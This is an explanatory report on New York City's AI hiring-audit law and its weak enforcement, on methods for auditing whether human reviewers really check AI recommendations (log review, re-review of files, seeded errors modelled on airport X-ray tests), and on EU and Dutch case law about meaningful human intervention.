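New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers only tools that an employer relies on heavily when screening people for jobs or promotions. Employers judge for themselves whether their software meets that test, much as Singapore's proposal would let a bank rate its own reliance on AI. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for the audit results. By November 2024 they had found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, which often includes automated screening.

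### What the bias audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and its rules allow an employer or employment agency to use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor.

The main result is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool recommends interviewing 50 men and 40 women. The women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the figure, though other discrimination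 laws still apply.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer may use the scores very differently. Say 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each group score above the median. The rates are equal, so the ratio is 1. But if recruiters interview only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, then 8% of the men and 2% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

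An impact ratio also doesn't measure mistakes. A tool that turned away half of the qualified applicants in every group could still score 1. The audit therefore doesn't provide the error rate needed to estimate how many wrong recommendations recruiters accept.

To calculate a selection rate, the auditor may count either the people who moved forward in the hiring process or the people to whom the tool gave a certain classification. Comparing the two groups would show how often recruiters departed from the tool, which is close to a measure of reliance, but the auditor has to report only one rate.

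The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants and the impact ratios, and keep it there for at least six months after last using the tool. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

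The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe about $547,000 for the missing audit.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only if an employer uses a tool's output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules say that this means doing one of three things:

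- relying solely on the output, with no other factors considered
- giving the output more weight than any other criterion
- using the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

All three describe what the employer's staff do with the software. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that two employers could use identical models and have different legal duties. An applicant might be entitled to a published audit at one company but not the other.

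Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and its written policy may be a poor guide. Suppose a company's policy weights the tool's score at 30% in hiring decisions, and the application and the interview at 35% each. On paper, the score is the least important of the three, so the company concludes that the law doesn't apply. But 1,000 people apply, and the recruiter opens only the 50 applications with the highest scores. For the other 950, the score is the only factor anyone considers, which seems to fit the first item on the city's list. A bias audit wouldn't uncover this, and the company has no reason to commission one.

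A manager may sincerely believe that recruiters treat the score as one factor among several because she told them to. But in the experiments on over-reliance, people accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers even with no time limit, so telling recruiters to use their own judgement is weak evidence that they do.

In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann says that companies escape the law by claiming some human involvement. Human involvement doesn't by itself exempt a tool, since the rules' example of a covered tool screens résumés early in the process and plays no part in the final decision. But Schellmann is right that companies can easily make the claim. Wright and colleagues found employers stating on their websites that they did not rely *solely* on such tools, which isn't enough for an exemption. One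 employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

### What the published audits can and can't show

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

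The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

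Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to comply, so these numbers don't establish a compliance rate of 5%. If the students found no audit on an employer's website, the employer may not use a tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. The audit may also be on the website, in a place where the students didn't look. Because of this uncertainty, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", an outsider can't count the employers that break the law.

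The employers' replies suggest that the law's scope explains much of why it revealed so little. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The group is small and probably not typical, and it is unclear from the replies how many of the 23 used no tool and how many judged that they relied on one too little for the law to apply. One of the other companies said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

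Employers may also be publishing only good results. Of 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet they report that auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), had found that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. These are auditors' impressions, and a tally of unpublished audits would be much better evidence. But employers have a plausible motive to withhold poor results, since a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone suing for discrimination, and a lawyer might well advise that the city's fine is the smaller risk.

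Missing data also weakens the published figures. Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits from 44 reports and found that employers often lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, and rejects another 50 people whose sex is unknown. If all 50 are women, the tool selected 45 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues showed that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8 in the real audits too.

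An audit may also describe other companies' applicants. The rules let employers that use the same tool share one audit based on their combined data. Each must contribute its own records unless it has never used the tool before. Pooling data makes sense for measuring how a model scores people, because a small employer may have too few applicants for a reliable figure. But the combined figures would hide any difference between a company whose recruiters read every application and one whose recruiters read only the top 50.

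Gerchick and colleagues report that Groves and colleagues found auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. Employers usually rent these tools, and the vendor holds the model and its training data. A deployer audit would avoid part of this problem, because an employer knows how many recruiters it has and how many applications it received.

### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The fullest summary of the review is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for a consulting firm that offers bias audits.

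The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in those two years, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. To find out why, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, and pretended to have a complaint. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take her complaint to the employer it concerned.

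Better call handling might not have produced many more complaints. A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether a tool scored her, let alone whether the recruiter gave the score more weight than her application. She would need to know both to tell whether the law protected her.

The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public postings. Nobody had fully investigated these, and some companies may have had more than one, but the gap suggests that the department's checks were superficial. DLA Piper notes that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office on possible violations.

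The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. Both reviews therefore left out employers that had decided the law didn't apply to them. The Comptroller's staff also looked for leads in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints. But even a perfect inspection of the 32 would only have improved the bias audits of companies that were already trying to comply. It would not have shown how their recruiters used the results.

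The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its dependence on complaints. The first point is weak because the department had barely looked beyond companies with published audits. But the Comptroller couldn't show that non-compliance was widespread.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, and make more use of interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documents. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

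Inspectors could learn more about reliance from interviews and demonstrations than from anything the law requires employers to publish. An inspector who watches a recruiter work through a list of applicants will see whether the recruiter scrolls past the first page. Recruiters will probably take more care while someone is watching, so the inspector should also ask for records of which applications they opened the previous month.

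### Changes in 2026

The department has since become more assertive. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Those could include Local Law 144, but the department's early initiatives also cover pricing, subscriptions and customer service.

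In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) described the same duties to audit, publish and notify, and warned employers that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. City politicians have also proposed an AI office that would run an online complaint portal and could recommend enforcement action. The office might fix the misdirected calls, but to complain, applicants would still have to know that a tool had screened them.

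Another new measure directly covers how tools are used, though only within the city's own workforce. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the hiring and daily work of city employees, including any feedback from the employees. Officials could use the study to ask whether staff have time to question a tool's output. A report is due within three months of the study's completion, but the law sets no deadline for completing the study.

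### Which records would have helped?

The law's poor results have three explanations that are easy to confuse. Its scope was narrow and employers decided for themselves whether it covered them, so many may have had no duty to publish anything, or believed they had none. Enforcement was weak, so employers that broke the law had little to fear. And the auditors examined the tools' outputs instead of how recruiters used the tools. Three kinds of employer records would have helped with these problems to different degrees.

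| Record | Narrow scope | Weak enforcement | Auditing outputs instead of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' caseloads | Could show that recruiters had no time to consider much besides the score | Could help the city choose whom to inspect | Would show how many applications staff could have read properly |
| Ranking cut-offs | Could show that the score alone eliminated some applicants | Would give inspectors a specific fact to check | Would let auditors calculate impact ratios at the cut-off recruiters used |
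| Rejected recommendations | Could help show whether the score outweighed recruiters' own views | Little help on their own | Would show how often recruiters departed from the tool, but not whether they were right |

Ranking cut-offs would have been the most useful for deciding whom the law covers. If nobody opens an application below a certain score, the employer can't plausibly say that the score was a minor factor for those applicants. A recruiter who always stops after the first two pages of results has created a cut-off, even if the software has no formal setting for one, and a log of opened applications would show it.

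Caseloads are less conclusive. If a proper reading takes three minutes, a recruiter with two eight-hour days to review 1,000 applications can read at most 320 of them. She may have chosen those 320 by the tool's score. But if she chose them by a simple requirement, such as a nursing licence, the tool might have had little influence.

Rejected recommendations are the hardest to interpret. Suppose a recruiter rejects 20 of the tool's 1,000 recommendations. If she disagreed with only those 20, her own view prevailed every time. If she disagreed with 100 and gave way 80 times, the tool's output was overruling her judgment, which would fall under the third item on the city's list. To tell these cases apart, the employer would need a record of her opinion from before she saw each recommendation. More rejections wouldn't necessarily mean better hiring, either. In the study of 15 companies, the managers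 who most often overrode a hiring test made worse hires.

These records would not have helped 311 calls reach the right office, and the department would still have had to ask for them. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department may enforce it proactively. According to WilmerHale, the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but that doesn't settle whether the department could use one to obtain recruiters' caseloads under this law.

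The choice of what to audit was the most serious of the three problems for anyone trying to detect over-reliance. A wider scope and strict enforcement would have given the city thousands of impact ratios, but it still would not have known whether recruiters read the applications that the tools ranked low.

Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They acknowledge that the present rule may encourage employers to rely less on these tools. Some employers may have started reading more applications, but others could get the same exemption by rewriting a policy. The proposal would remove the incentive to do that. The city could then include reliance in the audit, though it would also have to require employers to keep the necessary records. Under the present rule, an employer has a good reason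 not to find out how closely its recruiters follow the score, because the answer could make it subject to the law.

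## How could an auditor test whether human review works?

New York's auditors tested hiring tools but not the recruiters who used them. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing both. In a model audit, the auditor varies an algorithm's inputs and records its outputs. In a sociotechnical audit, she also varies what the algorithm shows people and measures how they respond. At an insurer, she could mix a few deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones and count how many the reviewers accept.

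### Proposals for auditing people and systems together

Lam and colleagues tried their method on online advertising. They paid volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the adverts they received. In the first week, people saw their usual adverts. The researchers then paired the volunteers at random and swapped each pair's adverts for a week, so each person saw adverts aimed at a stranger. In all, 244 people completed the study.

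People preferred their own adverts, rating their interest at 3.89 on a seven-point scale in the first week, compared with 2.74 for the stranger's in the second. But when the researchers asked about individual adverts, interest in the stranger's was about 17% higher after the week of swapping than before it. Lam and colleagues suggest that targeted adverts may succeed partly because people see them repeatedly. The evidence for this is thin, because no group kept its own adverts in the second week, and in the main statistical model the change between the weeks was significant only for whether people recognised an advert, not for how much it interested them.

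The swap is still useful to an auditor, because recording the adverts alone would not have shown how people respond to different ones. But these volunteers had no caseload or manager, and an irrelevant advert does little damage. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that journalists who investigated an algorithm used in bail and sentencing could not have tested different algorithms on judges. An auditor of insurance claims has the same problem unless she can stop the wrong decisions from taking effect.

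Green (2021) argues that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show that its planned form of human oversight works. He worries that a promise of human oversight lets agencies and their vendors avoid responsibility for harm. To test the oversight, the agency could start with laboratory experiments on laypeople and then test the staff who would do the job. The public would review the evidence, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval. After adoption, the agency would also track overrides.

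Requiring an agency to show that human review works before relying on it puts the burden on the right party. Poland's employment service, for example, would have had to show that advisers could correct the profiling program. But an agency could pass the test by giving staff 15 minutes per case, then a year later cut the time to one minute. Green himself told the *Financial Times* that overseers have tight schedules and many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). The test should therefore use the caseload that staff will really have, and somebody should repeat it when the caseload changes. A private insurer doesn't need democratic approval, but a state regulator could ask it for the same evidence.

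In the summer of 2025, researchers from several fields met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to discuss what effective oversight requires. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a working group there proposed measuring costs, the knowledge and mental workload of staff, the time they take to resolve a problem, and the AI's performance with and without oversight. The last measure is the most useful because it shows whether reviewers improve the decisions. The group also suggested checking whether interventions follow the organisation's protocols. This check could mislead an auditor, because reviewers can follow protocol and still accept a wrong result, as Australia's aged-care assessors do when they accept a home-support level that is too low.

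In March 2026 Gaube and colleagues published a framework that grew out of the seminar, with three levels of ambition for human oversight. A person may be expected to take over when the AI fails, to detect and correct its errors, or to work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. Most of the bail judges described earlier would not reach the third level. An insurer that promises a human check on every refusal has promised at least to detect errors, so an auditor can fairly hold it to that.

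Gaube and colleagues also provide a template that auditors can use to record who oversees a system and how. When they applied it to a hiring example, they noticed that two people shared the job of overseeing the AI and that each might leave it to the other. A completed template can reveal such a gap, but it doesn't show whether anyone catches errors. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to test whether oversight meets legal requirements.

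### Documents and logs

An auditor can build a full procedure from these ideas and from methods that other industries use. Suppose an insurer's claims unit has two teams of ten reviewers, who handle the same kinds of claim with the same AI. Each reviewer has six hours a day for casework. Reviewers on the north team each decide 90 claims a day, and those on the south team each decide 30.

The auditor first asks for the override rule, pay plans, performance targets and staffing tables. She wants every version from the past two years, because the company may soften a target when it hears an audit is coming. She also asks whether anyone has tested what the reviewers miss, since U.S. Bank's compliance staff rarely volunteered such information. The staffing tables show that the north team has an average of four minutes per claim and the south team has 12. The north team's managers receive a bonus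 based on the number of claims closed.

The auditor should request the logs before staff know what she plans to measure. Suppose the logs show that the north team overrides 1% of the AI's recommendations and the south team 3%. She can't yet tell which team is doing better, but she can look for patterns worth explaining. For example, a reviewer who makes all their overrides in the morning may be tired or short of time by the afternoon.

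Logs are also easy to game. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines what happened when the government set targets for England's health service and punished managers who missed them. Patients did benefit, and LSE quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as saying that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". But some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside, because the four-hour limit on emergency waits began only when patients entered the building. Some ambulance services, which had to reach urgent calls within eight minutes, recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just inside that limit. A companion article by Bevan and Hood, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, warns that when reported figures meet a target, outsiders can't distinguish real success from gaming.

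An insurer could game an audit of human review in much the same way.

| Tactic | Effect on the logs | Checks that resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers give staff a quota of overrides | The override rate rises | Re-review a sample of overrides, and test whether staff reverse recommendations that are right |
| Staff hold files open | Reviews look longer | Compare total logged time with hours worked, and see which documents staff opened |
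| Staff paste in reasons | Every decision has an explanation | Search for repeated wording, and compare the reasons with the files |

The number of claims closed is harder to disguise than the time spent on each. A north reviewer who closes 90 claims in six hours can't have spent 12 minutes on each, even if the logs record that time. If the company sets a three-minute minimum and thousands of files close a few seconds after that mark, the auditor should be as suspicious of those times as of the ambulance times.

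Repeated wording is weaker evidence, because many claims fail for the same reason. The auditor can take a sample of files with identical explanations and check whether the explanation fits each one. If 20 refusals cite a missing doctor's letter and 12 of the files contain one, somebody pasted the explanation into those 12 without reading the file.

### Confidential interviews

The auditor, not the manager, should choose whom to interview. With only 20 reviewers, she can speak to all of them, which makes it harder for managers to guess who complained. She should also contact people who left recently, because they risk less by speaking openly.

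Questions about particular events usually produce better evidence than questions about attitudes. The auditor might ask a reviewer to describe the last time she disagreed with the AI, what she did about it, how long it took and how her manager reacted. The auditor could also use Gaube and colleagues' conditions for successful oversight to ask whether the reviewer can notice and interpret what matters in a file, and whether intervening is practical. A north reviewer may have access to doctors' letters, for example, but if each takes two minutes to load, opening one uses half her time for the claim.

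The auditor should interview staff before she reads many files, because they may know where the AI tends to go wrong. If several say that it misreads handwritten notes, she can examine extra claims that contain such notes. She should keep those claims separate from her random sample, or she will overestimate the AI's error rate.

### File re-review

Next, the auditor draws 400 claims at random from each team. Two experts decide each claim independently, and a third settles any disagreement. The experts don't see the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's decision or the name of the team, because they too can defer to a machine or a colleague.

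The experts first decide each claim using only what the file contained on the day of the original decision. The auditor then obtains any missing records she can, and the experts decide again. This separates errors that a careful reviewer could have seen in the file from errors that only the added records reveal. Suppose they find the following.

| Per 400 claims | North team, 4 minutes each | South team, 12 minutes each |
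|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations by the AI | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff corrected | 4 | 12 |
| Accepted errors visible in the file | 24 | 16 |
| Accepted errors not visible in the file | 12 | 12 |

The north team's over-reliance rate is 90% and the south team's is 70%. For errors that were visible in the file, the rates are 86% and 57%. Each of these last two rates comes from only 28 errors, so the true rate for visible errors is probably between 67% and 96% for the north team and between 37% and 76% for the south team.

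The auditor should also report how often the experts disagreed. If the first two gave different answers on 60 of the 400 claims, the count of 40 AI errors depends heavily on the third expert. A company could then reasonably argue that some of the "errors" were matters of judgement.

At 15 minutes per claim, the first two experts need 200 hours for each team, not counting the third expert or the second stage. But unlike an artificial test, re-review finds real people whose claims the insurer wrongly refused. The insurer should reopen those claims without waiting for the audit to finish.

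### Seeded tests and the airport precedent

Most of the files in a re-review contain no error, so the experts read 400 files to find 40 with errors. In a seeded test, the auditor places recommendations she knows are wrong among the real ones.

Airports have done something similar for more than 20 years. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a security officer reports something suspicious, she immediately sees on the screen whether it was a test. If it was, the software removes the fake and she examines the bag again, in case it also contains a real weapon. She also gets a message if she misses the fake, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle behind threat image projection to a 1964 discussion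 of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

The largest study of whether these tests measure anything useful is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. It compared 1.2 million tests of 728 officers at a European airport from 2015 to 2019 with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more fakes also tended to catch more real items. The estimates imply that if an officer with an average score on the fakes finds 79% of the real items, one whose score is a standard deviation higher finds about 85%.

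But officers did better on the fakes than in the covert tests, so an auditor shouldn't treat their score on the fakes as the share of real threats they catch. If claims reviewers catch 60% of seeded errors, they may well catch a smaller share of the AI's real errors.

Airports use the scores to judge individual officers, and EU rules require those who score too low to retrain. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per officer were enough for a rough comparison when the fakes were hard enough, but decisions with consequences for the officer needed an average of 214. The airport put fakes in about 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a north reviewer would take 38 working days to see 100 seeded errors, and a south reviewer would take 115 working days.

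An auditor can judge a whole team with far fewer. Suppose she spreads 30 wrong recommendations across the north team and the reviewers accept all of them. If their true acceptance rate were 90%, the probability of this would be

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042, or about 4%.

If the team accepts all 30 errors, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it accepts more than 90% of such errors, because a team with a true acceptance rate of 90% or lower would accept all 30 less than 5% of the time. If the team accepts 24 of the 30, the estimate is less precise, and the true rate is probably between 61% and 92%.

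The calculation treats the 30 results as independent. If one careless reviewer received 15 of the seeded errors, the auditor would learn little about the other nine reviewers. The calculation also applies only to errors like the ones seeded. A company could get a perfect score by choosing errors that anyone would notice, so the auditor should choose them.

### Making the seeds realistic

Even airports struggle to make realistic test images. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 of them. The officers judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but 8% when it had added the weapon to a bag. Officers who learn to recognise the flaws may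 start looking for them instead of for weapons.

For a claims unit, the best seeds are probably the AI's own mistakes. The re-review found 28 visible errors in each team's sample, so the auditor can give the north and south teams copies of each other's files, changing the names and dates but keeping the AI's original wording. To check that the copies look genuine, she can mix them with ordinary claims and ask reviewers at another office to pick them out. The US Federal Aviation Administration planned a stricter check, which was to compare how officers perform on fake and real threats (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000, *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*).

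The auditor should also seed some recommendations that she knows are correct. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms properly because the airport's software recorded only the total number of rejected bags. Many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. In a claims unit, the auditor can count how many of these correct recommendations staff reverse, which would also expose an override quota.

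### Protecting patients and staff

Nobody should lose treatment because of a test. If the auditor uses copies of closed claims under invented names, no real patient is waiting for a decision. The software must stop these seeded claims from producing letters or payments, and the insurer must keep them out of its statistics and AI training data. Someone outside the unit should hold a list of the seeded claims and check every day that none has got past these controls. That person also needs to intercept phone calls, because a conscientious reviewer might try to contact a doctor about a patient who doesn't exist.

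The auditor should avoid changing recommendations on live claims. If she has no alternative, an independent reviewer must decide each of those claims before the insurer acts on it. A simulation is safer. Langer and colleagues report that a Dagstuhl group saw value in sandbox environments, which are copies of a system cut off from the real one. But reviewers may work differently in a simulation because they know that no patient is affected.

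The test can also harm real patients indirectly, by taking reviewers' time away from their claims. Thirty extra claims at 12 minutes each take six hours, so the insurer should reduce the team's quota to make room for them. With three seeded errors per reviewer, the results are too uncertain to justify disciplining anyone, so the auditor should agree with the insurer beforehand that the insurer will use the results only to judge the unit.

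### When reviewers expect a test

Staff should probably know that tests can happen, because secret tests may damage their trust in the company. But people who expect a test may check more carefully. Seeding errors also makes them more common, and Buser and colleagues cite research showing that people are better at spotting targets that appear more often. If an AI is wrong in 1% of claims and the auditor seeds errors into another 3%, reviewers will see about four times as many errors as usual. Airports want this effect because real bombs are so rare that officers might otherwise stop expecting them.

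An auditor who wants to measure ordinary behaviour should therefore use few seeds and spread them over several weeks. She can announce months ahead that tests may occur, without giving dates. She should also watch the override rate on real claims. If the north team's rate rises from 1% to 4% when the test begins, the test has changed how the team works. That might be good for patients, but the test result wouldn't describe the team's normal performance.

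A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. Reviewers who accept all 30 errors when they know about the test are unlikely to be more careful the rest of the time, but reviewers who catch 25 may be checking more carefully than usual.

Immediate feedback, as at airports, would help staff learn. In an experiment described earlier, feedback combined with bonuses helped people reject a chatbot's wrong answers. But immediate feedback would also reveal that a test was under way. Airport officers may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no fake. In a one-off audit, the auditor should wait until the end to give feedback. If the insurer makes seeded tests permanent, it could give feedback straight away and replace the seeds regularly, since staff will learn to recognise old ones.

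### Comparing teams with different caseloads

The north team accepts more visible errors than the south team, but its caseload may not be the reason. It may have less experienced reviewers or a manager who discourages overrides. The auditor can compare reviewers with similar experience, but she can't be sure she has thought of every difference.

The auditor would get a better answer from a small experiment that, like Lam and colleagues' study, changes what some people experience. The insurer would choose five of the north team's reviewers at random and cut their quota from 90 claims a day to 30 for two months. It should not raise the south team's quota, because that could harm patients. The auditor would place seeded errors in all ten reviewers' work during the second month. The first month would give the reviewers with the lower quota time to slow down. They may need it, because participants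 in the experiment with sick aliens kept hurrying after the researchers removed the timer.

The number of seeded errors an auditor needs depends on the size of the effect she expects. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 86% against 57%, she needs about 40 seeded errors in each group. For a difference like the 59% against 41% in the alien experiment, she needs about 120 in each group. An audit with 30 per group could therefore easily miss a difference that matters.

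If the experiment confirmed that the caseload caused the whole gap between the teams, the insurer could estimate how many wrong decisions a lower caseload would prevent. The north team decides 18,000 claims in a month of 20 working days. If the AI makes visible errors in 7% of them, the team sees 1,260 errors a month and accepts about 1,080. At the south team's rate, it would accept 720. The lower caseload would therefore prevent about 360 wrong decisions a month, though some of those would be mistaken payments that hurt no patient.

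The insurer would need 30 reviewers instead of ten to do this. Each of the 20 new reviewers would prevent 18 wrong decisions a month, which may be well worth the expense if the claims are for cancer treatment but less so if they are for spectacles. A cheaper change might also work. If doctors' letters take two minutes to load, faster software would give reviewers more time to read them, and the auditor could test the effect of that change in the same way.

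### When is a model audit needed too?

Lam and colleagues argue that every sociotechnical audit must include an audit of the algorithm. Re-reviewing the files is in effect a small algorithm audit, because it compares the AI's recommendations with the experts' answers.

Reviewers can't detect some errors by reading one file at a time. Suppose an AI estimates how long patients need rehabilitation, and its estimates are two days too short for people who live alone. Each estimate may look reasonable, and reviewers might approve it. The pattern would appear only if someone compared thousands of estimates with how the patients recovered. Giving reviewers more time per claim wouldn't help them find it, so the remedy is to fix the model.

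The auditor also needs fresh evidence about the model whenever the insurer updates it, because seeds made from the old version's mistakes may not resemble the new version's. For example, if the old version was wrong in 10% of cases and staff accepted half of its errors, there would be 500 wrong decisions per 10,000 claims. If the new version is wrong in only 5% of cases, but its mistakes are subtler and staff accept 95% of them, there would still be 475. A model audit alone would show that the error rate had halved, and a seeded test with the old mistakes would show that staff still caught half of them. Both results would be correct, but patients would face almost as many wrong decisions as before.

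## When does the law treat human review as real, and who can demand the evidence?

In the last example, the auditor could plant wrong recommendations among real claims only because the insurer let her. Without that cooperation, she would need a legal power to demand records and a legal reason to do so. Several laws provide a reason because they treat a decision differently depending on whether a person really took part in it, which makes a reviewer's time, training and authority relevant.

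These laws don't prohibit over-reliance itself. A reviewer who studies a file for 15 minutes and wrongly agrees with the AI has probably complied with most of them, while one who approves a correct refusal in two seconds may not have. The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as involvement that improves the system's decisions. Courts and regulators mostly require less than this, only that the reviewer was able to change the decision and genuinely considered it. This is easier to prove because nobody has to establish what the right decision was.

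### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let her obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

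The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read this broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score but not the factors behind it or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

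The CJEU held that a credit agency's calculation of a score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was concerned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score worked.

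SCHUFA's legal duties therefore depend partly on what loan officers do at other companies. A bank's refusal rate for each range of scores is evidence of how much its loan officers rely on the score, but it can overstate that reliance. If a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, its loan officers might have refused most of them without any score, because they saw the same unpaid debts in the applicants' own papers. Comparing applicants who have similar incomes and debts but different scores would be more informative. The Court set no threshold, so a bank that refused 80% of low scorers could still argue that it didn't draw strongly on the score.

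The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. It said that organisations must be able to demonstrate that they process personal data lawfully, which will be difficult for an organisation with no record of what its reviewers did.

### How the Amsterdam court judged Uber's reviewers

Four Uber drivers went to court after the company deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialist team then investigated under internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. The lower court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, by the law firm De Clercq.

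In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Under the protocols, staff were supposed to consider facts beyond the software's output. But BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts that Uber didn't explain how staff had influenced these decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków and that Uber hadn't shown the team's role to be much more than symbolic. The court had no examples or figures of the team speaking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

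Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating the account. Nobody disputed this, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

The two courts heard about the same kind of review, but the appeal court wanted evidence of what the staff had done. An interview is easy to prove, but it is an imperfect sign of independent judgement, because a careless investigator could interview a driver and still follow the software, while a careful one could clear him from trip records without phoning him. Better evidence would be the number of fraud signals the team received, the number it dismissed and its reasons. If the team had dismissed 150 of 1,000 signals, its role would be hard to call symbolic, even if some of those dismissals were mistakes.

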